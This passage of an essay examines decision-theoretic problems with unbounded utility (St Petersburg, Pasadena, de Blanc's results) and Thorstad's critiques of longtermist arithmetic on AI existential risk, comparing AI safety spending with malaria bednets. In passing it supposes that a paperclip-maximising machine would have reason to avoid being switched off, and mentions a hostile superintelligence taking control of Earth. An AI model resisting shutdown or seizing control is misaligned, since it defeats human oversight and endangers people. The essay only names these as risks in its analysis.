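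No real casino could pay such prizes. If the game is capped at 30 tosses, with no prize for a player who hasn't won by then, the top prize is about $1.07 billion and the expected prize is $30. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that calling the offer unrealistic doesn't help, because any chance above zero that it is genuine, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite.

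In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér answered that money matters less to people the more they have. If the utility of a prize is the square root of its size in dollars, the game has an expected utility of 2.41, the same as $5.83 for certain. But if the prizes are raised to $4, $16, $64 and so on, their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that prizes can be chosen to do this whenever utility has no upper limit, because there is always some prize with a utility of at least 2 for the first toss, 4 for the second, 8 for the third, and so on. The prizes could also be lives or days in heaven.

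### The Pasadena game

An infinite expected value can still be ranked above any finite one, but the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, has no expected value. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads, but wins money if that happens on an odd-numbered toss and loses money if it happens on an even-numbered one.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
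|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | +$2 | −$2 | +$2.67 | −$4 | +$6.40 | −$10.67 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Product | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 |

Added from left to right, the products approach 0.69. If we take two wins for every loss, the sum is 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which still uses every product exactly once but approaches 1.04. The wins alone and the losses alone each add up to infinity, so we can reach any total by choosing the order.

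The payoffs and their probabilities do not determine an order, although following the order of the tosses may seem natural. A wheel with one sector for each result would give the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and its sectors have no natural order.

### An agent that considers every computable hypothesis

An agent is unlikely to be offered either game in practice, but it can face a similar problem just by giving some probability to a wide enough range of hypotheses. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) studied an idealised agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis that fits its observations and can be expressed as a computer program. He proved that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of anything it has not yet tried is undefined.

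Utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink, as with the threats of Pascal's mugger. De Blanc shows that for infinitely many hypotheses, the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1 or at most −1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge. This problem arises even without a mugger, because the agent comes up with the threats and promises itself.

The proof requires that the agent's probabilities do not shrink too fast, meaning that a computer must be able to calculate a positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis. A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on what they perceive. De Blanc admits that the assumption about perception is questionable, since it is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about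 your family. An agent could escape the result by caring about something other than its perceptions, by having a utility function that no computer can calculate, or by considering fewer hypotheses. He thinks the simplest escape may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility exists.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to build such an agent, but it does not make the paperclip machine harmless. A machine whose utility stops increasing at 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips has a bounded utility function, and it still has a reason to avoid being switched off.

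### Sure losses and lotteries better than themselves

Several arguments aim to show that people with unbounded utilities have irrational preferences even if they find another way to compare gambles whose expected utilities are undefined.

The philosopher Vann McGee designed a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe it with a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails:

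| | Tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | +$1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | +$0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | +$0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | +$0.0625 |

The bets continue for ever in the same pattern. (Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has a probability of zero.) Every bet is favourable, and the expected values add up to $2. But anyone who takes them all loses exactly $1, whichever toss is the first to land tails.

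The trap works only on someone who values money without limit and accepts infinitely many bets. In *trust in bayes*, Yudkowsky replies that he would stop after a large number of them. Someone who takes only the first ten has a 511 in 512 chance of losing $1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, for an expected gain of almost $2. Each further bet would add a little more, so there is no best plan.

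Yudkowsky adds that bounded utility does not prevent this kind of problem. Suppose nobody can have more than $1. A trader could still offer you 75 cents tomorrow for your 50 cents today, then 87.5 cents the day after for those 75 cents, and so on. If you always accepted, you would never have anything to spend.

Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar point with an example in which Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She can safely eat any finite number of pieces, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does with the others, but eating them all gets her expelled. They conclude that the problem comes from how people reason about infinitely many decisions, and that a rational person's utilities may be unbounded. McGee's bets are therefore weak evidence against unbounded utility.

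Fanatics are also certain to regret some individual swaps of lotteries, and *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a case in which this costs money. Lin has a ticket for a St Petersburg game, and someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game and add $100. Lin pays $50 for the ride there and back, but on the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own undrawn ticket now looks better, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

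Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to a question, such as how much a ticket has won, then it is at least as good overall, even if the list of answers is infinite. The version for finite lists is a standard part of decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting the finite version, such as that nobody should pay to avoid useful information, support the infinite version equally well.

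They prove that people who satisfy the principle, and whose preferences are complete and transitive, cannot have an endless series of options each at least twice as good as the last. This rules out ordinary unbounded utilities but still allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. For instance, someone might prefer any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park.

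The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2022 without assuming that a utility function exists. His *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* include a lottery that comes out better than itself. In this example, each prize after the first two is three times as large as the one before:

| Probability | Lives | The same lottery in two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | A coin toss for 0 or 1 |
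| 1/4 | 1 | A coin toss for 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | A coin toss for 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | A coin toss for 0 or 27 |

The last two columns describe the same lottery. In the two-stage version, the chance of 0 lives is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the chance of 1 life is 1/4, the chance of 3 is 1/8, and so on. But in every row the coin toss is better than the certain number beside it. For example, an even chance of 9 lives is better than 3 for certain. So the lottery is better than itself, which is absurd.

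We can avoid the contradiction only by denying either that outcomes can keep improving like this or that replacing every part of a lottery with something better improves the whole, even when there are infinitely many parts. Christiano shows that an even weaker principle fails if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. The principle is that if every lottery in a mixture is worse than a given outcome, so is the mixture.

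Several readers objected that unbounded utilities are harmless if very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough, because lotteries like this one then never arise. Christiano answered that his own uncertainty about matters such as the number of happy people already seems to behave like the St Petersburg game. Someone who expects probabilities to fall faster as the stakes grow can reject that claim.

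### Whether the future has an expected value

In 2020 Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, criticized strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the distant future, for relying on undefined expected values. He was responding to an example by two of its supporters, in which a donor called Shivani has $10,000. If the future holds a quadrillion lives, she can save an expected 100 by helping to prevent a repressive world government, or about 3 by paying for protection against malaria. Masrani objected that the expected size of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures, including one for each whole number that someone might shout out. In the discussion of *A case against strong longtermism*, he wrote that Shivani is "comparing 3 lives to NaN", a programmer's abbreviation for "not a number".

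This does not follow, because a quantity with infinitely many possible values can have an expected value if the probabilities of larger values fall fast enough. For example, the expected number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2.

Other critics replied that Masrani's argument proves too much. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani quotes Thornley's point that there are infinitely many ways to roll a die, because someone might shout any number while it is in the air, but the chance of a 1 is still one in six. Another critic said that Masrani's reasoning would rule out assigning probabilities to the number of guests at a Christmas party.

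Masrani's answer relies on the Pasadena game. If you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and there is a tiny chance that you will play the game after the pizza, the expected value of choosing pizza is undefined, so you cannot compare it with that of Chinese food. Masrani blames the demand that a rational person have a probability for everything. He regards probabilities as tools to use where they work. One in six works for dice, and anyone can check it, but nobody has data about the next billion years.

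That lets him plan his party, but it also changes his objection. He accepts that longtermists may likewise assume they will never play the Pasadena game, as long as they can defend their assumptions. His remaining complaint, that their numbers lack evidence, is serious, but it concerns the quality of the numbers and not whether the sum exists.

Some philosophers sympathetic to longtermism do see a problem with the sum. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports probabilities like those of the Pasadena game or of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are so common that the average of a sample does not converge, however large the sample grows. He argues that existing extensions of expected value theory cannot handle this case, and proposes a new one that would preserve the argument for longtermism. In *Longtermism in an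 Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson add that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

### Putting a limit on utility

The best-known remedy is a bounded utility function. One example, where *n* is the number of happy lives, is

*u*(*n*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*n*/*k*</sup>

The utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. More lives are always better, but no number of them has a utility above 1. The constant *k* sets how quickly extra lives lose their importance. If *k* is 10 billion:

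| Lives already | Utility | Added by a billion more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 10 billion | 0.632 | 0.035 |
| 50 billion | 0.993 | 0.00064 |
| 100 billion | 0.99995 | 0.0000043 |

Expected utility now always exists, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. A St Petersburg game whose prizes are 2 lives, 4 lives, 8 lives and so on is worth about the same as 33 lives for certain, and larger prizes cannot make its value infinite.

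Utility also needs a lower limit. If negative values of *n* represent lives of misery, the formula above falls without limit, so negative values need a separate formula. For example, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI programs that design their successors, and in this model even a small chance of a single catastrophic program can send expected utility to minus infinity.

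The first drawback is that further lives hardly count once many exist. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether a distant galaxy contains 100 billion happy people or none, and nobody knows the result. With *k* at 10 billion, and ignoring everyone else, the function ranks saving 50,000 lives if the galaxy is empty above saving a billion if it is full. Most people would say a life matters just as much either way. The function also ranks 100 billion lives for certain above a 99.99% chance of a quadrillion.

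Russell and Isaacs quote McGee's example about a single person. If your utility is bounded, there is some date so distant that you should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius and colleagues mention Methuselah, who would pay a dollar for even the smallest chance of a longer life if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function fits them. Russell and Isaacs find such cases persuasive and admit that they are "not sure what to think".

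Someone also has to choose *k*. Suppose the choice is between saving a million lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of 10<sup>16</sup> lives:

| *k* | Utility of a million lives | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | The million lives |
| 1 trillion | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | Practically equal |
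| 1 quadrillion | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | The gamble |

There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these values, so people can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Bounding utility ensures that the calculation has an answer, but with a large enough *k*, bets with a very small chance of success can still have the highest expected utility.

### Other remedies

One can also keep unbounded utilities and limit the gambles. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, shows that the standard theory can accommodate unbounded utilities if every gamble under consideration has a finite expected utility. This is enough for most business decisions, but it does not help a donor whose beliefs about the future give no finite expected utility.

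A reader of Christiano's post suggested that physics may allow only finitely many possible futures. One of them would then be the best, so utility would have an upper limit. But the donor would have to be certain of the physics, since even a small chance of an unlimited future could bring the problem back.

Ignoring small probabilities gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. The game is worth only $19 to someone who ignores any prize with a chance below one in a million. But this approach again raises all the difficulties of choosing a threshold.

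We can sometimes compare two options without assigning an expected value to either. A St Petersburg ticket plus a dollar is better than the same ticket alone, because it pays a dollar more however the coin lands. This works only if the options share the part that has no expected value. Here that part is the distant future, which an effort to prevent extinction is meant to change.

### Which arguments about AI are affected

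The problems with unbounded utilities do not affect the threat argument, which concerns the probability of a catastrophe and not its value. They also do not affect a priority argument that counts only people now alive, because the loss cannot exceed about 8.2 billion lives. Gowers's estimate is therefore well defined, even if it has other faults.

An expected total that includes future generations is finite as long as the number of future lives has a fixed limit. Without a limit, the total may be finite or infinite, depending on how quickly the probabilities fall as the numbers grow. Suppose the future may hold 10 billion lives, 20 billion, 40 billion and so on. If each size is a third as likely as the one before, it adds two-thirds as much to the expected total, and the total is finite. If each size is half as likely, every size adds the same amount and the total is infinite. Nobody has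 evidence good enough to tell whether the ratio is a third or a half for futures trillions of times larger than the present.

Bostrom avoids this by giving a 1% chance to 10<sup>52</sup> lives and considering no larger number. But someone who counts 10<sup>52</sup> lives because the stakes are large needs a reason not to count a smaller chance of 10<sup>100</sup>. That reason could be a physical limit on the number of lives or a bounded utility function. With a bounded function, the case for prioritizing AI risk may depend on *k*.

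However, critics cannot conclude that malaria treatment is the better choice. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for millions of years, so if the value of the distant future is undefined, the full value of saving her is undefined too. Comparing 3 lives with an undefined number means counting distant effects for only one of the options. If we leave them out for both, we are back to counting only people alive today.

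## Counting the value of the whole future

Even if the expected number of future lives is finite, a calculation based on it can be badly wrong. Many versions of the priority argument multiply a small cut in this century's risk by all the lives that could come later. Thorstad objects that those later people would have to survive dangers of their own.

### Crediting one precaution with every later life

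In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the number of future lives by multiplying the lives a region could support per century by the number of centuries civilisation might last there. Ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries on Earth gives 10<sup>14</sup>. Filling the Milky Way could raise the total to 10<sup>36</sup>, or to 10<sup>45</sup> with digital minds. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, since even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way contributes 10<sup>32</sup>. They also consider lower estimates of 10<sup>18</sup> and, for readers who rule out space settlement and digital minds, 10<sup>14</sup>.

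For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The money then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Their results for each $100 spent are:

| $100 spent on | Lives saved if 10<sup>24</sup> are expected | If 10<sup>18</sup> | If 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
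| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, only the AI work beats bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much such work achieves. They also point out that if a machine took over, it might fill the galaxy with AI minds whose welfare matters. An AI catastrophe would then not prevent all later lives, and its badness would depend on what those lives were like.

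### This century's risk and the risk of all centuries

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations like these often confuse two kinds of risk. Per-century risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability that one happens over a longer period.

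If the risk is 20% per century for the next ten centuries, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 10.7%. If people made this century completely safe, the chance would rise to 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or 13.4%. Eliminating this century's 20% risk therefore reduces the cumulative risk by only 2.7 percentage points.

Bostrom values cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. He multiplies the reduction by all the lives of a billion-year future, so the reduction must be in cumulative risk. Thorstad shows how demanding such a reduction can be. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years at a constant risk, the risk per century could be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (he gives 1.6, a small error). That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century.

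Anyone who estimates how much a project lowers this century's risk, and then treats the result as a reduction in cumulative risk, is equivocating on "risk". The size of the error depends on how dangerous later centuries will be, and it is small if they are almost safe. If the other nine centuries in the example carried no risk, making this one safe would raise the chance of surviving all ten by the full 20 points.

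### Other dangers and smaller populations

Preventing one kind of catastrophe is worth less if another kind is likely to follow. Thorstad's example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad keeps their other figures, adds a constant risk from all causes, and then limits the programme's effect to this century. With one of their three estimates of biological risk, the cost of each year of life saved changes as follows:

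| | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Allowing for other dangers | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Also limiting the effect to this century | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

At a 20% risk, other dangers reduce the programme's cost-effectiveness by a factor of 400, and limiting its effect to this century reduces it by another factor of five. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life. The original estimate is better than this benchmark, but both final estimates are far worse.

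He also objects to assuming that people will fill whatever space they have. MacAskill has written that if humanity keeps a population of 10 billion for 500 million years, five million groups of 10 billion people are still to come. But women now average about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the average is below the roughly two needed to keep a population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which is two or three groups of 10 billion.

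Settling space would not necessarily restore the larger numbers. In a model by Tarsney, people spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending $1 million on preventing extinction is then better than spending it on global health if later risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony grows for a thousand years before its people move on to the next star, about five light years away. That lowers the limit to about 0.145% per century.

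The fertility projection deserves the same scrutiny as a graph of AI progress because it extends a few decades of falling birth rates over many centuries. A change in culture or technology could reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that labour-saving machines and fertility treatment have not reversed it so far, and that children of large families often have small ones. These are good reasons to take the projection seriously, but they don't justify near certainty. He also accepts that the projection does not apply to digital minds, which people could program to multiply.

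### What it is worth to make one century safer

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) gives a more general argument, using a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The per-century risk, *r*, never changes, and any catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

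At a risk of 20%, this is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries.

1. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*.
2. Surviving it brings this century's value, *v*, and a future like the one above, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
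3. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of a proportional cut in risk does not depend on *r*, because *r* cancels out. When *r* is 20%, cutting it by 10% raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survivors can expect five centuries, including this one. When *r* is 2%, the same proportional cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survivors can expect 50 centuries. Both cuts are worth 0.1*v*.

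Comparing cuts of equal size in percentage points is even less favorable to arguments from high risk. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5*v*.

If a century holds 10 billion lives, a tenth of its value is a billion lives, which is still a great deal. But making this century completely safe cannot be worth more than one century's value, *v*, however long humanity might last in principle, so a minute cut in the risk is worth very little. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its current level would be worth a hundredth of one life.

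Thorstad tries to recover the larger figures by changing the model. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20% and 50*v* when it is 0.2%. Faster growth in value widens the gap between the two figures. If the risk is 20%, applying the 10% cut to every future century is worth only 0.56*v*, because most futures still end early at an 18% risk per century.

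The result changes completely if later centuries are safer. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and *r*′ in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*′ instead of *v*/*r*, so the cut is worth

*fr* × *v*/*r*′

With *f* = 0.1, *r* = 0.2 and *r*′ = 0.0001, this is 0.02 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*, or 2,000 times the earlier figure of 0.1*v*. A cut in this century's risk is worth more when that risk is high, and less when the risk in later centuries is high. In the simple model the two risks are equal, so their effects cancel.

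High risk now is therefore not enough to make risk reduction especially valuable, though supporters of the priority argument often assume it is. They also need to assume that we live in what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils, a dangerous period that soon gives way to much greater safety. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, if the risk stays at 20% until the dangerous period ends.

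| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts for several centuries, a higher risk can again make cutting it less valuable. With ten dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth 17*v* at a present risk of 2%, 39*v* at 10%, and 27*v* at 20%.

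### Reasons to expect safer centuries

People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that later technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning, risk should rise. He examines three reasons to expect it to fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad grants that it may, but doubts that this would lower the risk by a factor of thousands. For instance, a wiser world might unite to address existential risk, which each country might otherwise neglect because most of the people it threatens live elsewhere. But India and China each have over 15% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven.

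Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that growing wealth will bring safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on protection. In his economic model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model attributes danger to consumption, whereas AI and engineered diseases become dangerous through advances in technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

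The last hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Colonies around distant stars might be much safer, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia.

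These replies show that none of the three is likely to bring safety quickly by itself, but the risk could still fall. The prediction that later technology will be more dangerous also needs evidence, since some technology protects people.

### Whether aligned AI would bring the safety

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that people face every year, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. The danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI may be over if humanity survives it.

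Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 includes about 10% for AI. If only the AI risk disappeared after this century, later centuries would each have a risk of about 7%. Removing a tenth of the AI risk now, or one percentage point, would then be worth 0.01*v*/0.07, about 0.14*v*. For the value to get anywhere near 200*v*, AI would have to remove most of the other dangers too.

Some researchers expect this. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes Carl Shulman's view that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources, and that humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a secure state. This view has some force, since anyone who believes that a hostile machine could overcome all human opposition should find it plausible that an equally capable machine with good aims could find and shut down a secret weapons laboratory.

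Having that power does not guarantee using it well for a very long time. People might refuse to give any machine so much control, or AI might help invent new weapons faster than defences against them. A later risk of 0.01% per century corresponds to an expected 10,000 centuries of survival, so the protection would have to last about a million years.

Rethink Priorities divides the whole case into 18 premises, including claims that present risk is high, that aligned AI can solve other dangers and keep them solved, that the future will be good, and that morality gives great weight to creating it. It thinks it reasonable to give this version of the hypothesis a low probability, perhaps below 1%, but it reached that figure by judgement rather than by multiplying 18 estimates. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the probability that all 18 are true would be about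 15%. At 75% each, it would be about 0.6%. Rethink Priorities also calls its premises placeholders and accepts that the case may not need all of them.

### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that although Thorstad had called the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", a 1% chance of one would be enough. The arithmetic supports him. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.01 × 200*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*. That is about 21 times what the cut is worth if the risk is certain to stay at 20%.

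Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, for an estimated extinction risk of 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this annual risk is at least ten times too high. If it is a tenth as large, the chance of lasting that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two risk estimates equally credible should average the two chances of survival and get about 18%, which is half the optimistic answer but about 4,000 times the pessimistic one. The same reply gives a 5–10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author calls this a subjective judgement.

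Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad 2025) that a probability of 1% also needs evidence. The version of the hypothesis that produces enormous values claims that risk is 10–20% this century, will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that level or less, and will stay there for a million or even a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, but nobody thinks that describing such a future is enough to give it a probability of 1%.

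In the comments on the post, Chappell said that his 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works. He is right that "inconclusive" does not mean "negligible", and treating it that way would be an argument from ignorance. Thorstad is right that the dispute is then about the size of the probability, for which neither of them has derived a figure. In the example above, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a time of perils would be enough to double the value of the cut, while a 1 in 200 million chance would make almost no difference.

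Thorstad also answers that this move weakens the defenders' case. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If the long, safe future has a 1% probability, the chance that the money both prevents a catastrophe and secures such a future is about 1 in 10 million. Allowing for small populations or for doubts about the moral theory reduces that chance further. Several objections can therefore be serious together even if the calculation survives each of them separately.

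The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that Thorstad's corrections remove only a few factors of ten, whereas even a 0.01% chance of Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives contributes 10<sup>48</sup> expected lives. This answers the charge that the corrected total must be small, but it relies on fanaticism.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that a civilisation might create enormous value before it destroyed itself. Digital minds could make this possible, since people might create huge numbers of them within a century or two. Settling the galaxy is a much less promising route. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has only a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting 100 centuries, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover just 1,000 light years in that time.

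### Counting only people now alive

Some people care about making lives good but not about adding more good lives. *Paper summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's essay, explains that on this view the absence of future generations would not be such a loss. Leaving those generations out of the calculation also avoids the need to predict later risks or birth rates.

Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the risk from AI by 0.001 percentage points. The cost per life saved is then $1 billion divided by 0.001% of the lives at stake, so it is much lower when all future lives are counted.

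| Lives at stake | Number | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| A million years at 10 billion lives per century | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1 |
| The same population per century, with a constant 20% risk | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| Everyone yet to be born, if birth rates settle at 1.66 | 20–30 billion | $3,300–5,000 |
| People now alive | 8 billion | $12,500 |

Bednets save a life for about $4,000. AI safety work is no longer vastly more cost-effective than bednets once the calculation allows for later dangers or falling birth rates. If only people alive today count, bednets are more cost-effective.

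But the bottom row uses a deliberately low estimate of the danger, 0.1%. If $1 billion would still remove 1% of the risk, the cost per life saved is $3,300 using the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38%, and $250 using the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. These figures are somewhat too favorable to AI safety, because a catastrophe late in the century would kill few people who are alive today, and a child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average person. The 1% reduction is also a guess from 2021, when far fewer people worked on the problem. If $1 billion now removes only 0.1% of the risk, the cost per life at a 5% risk rises to $2,500, which is still less than the cost of saving a life with bednets.

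Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cost-effective enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today, and his arguments do little to challenge those. As most people would expect, such efforts are more valuable when risk is higher. If this century's risk doubles, a 10% cut saves twice as many people, however dangerous later centuries turn out to be.
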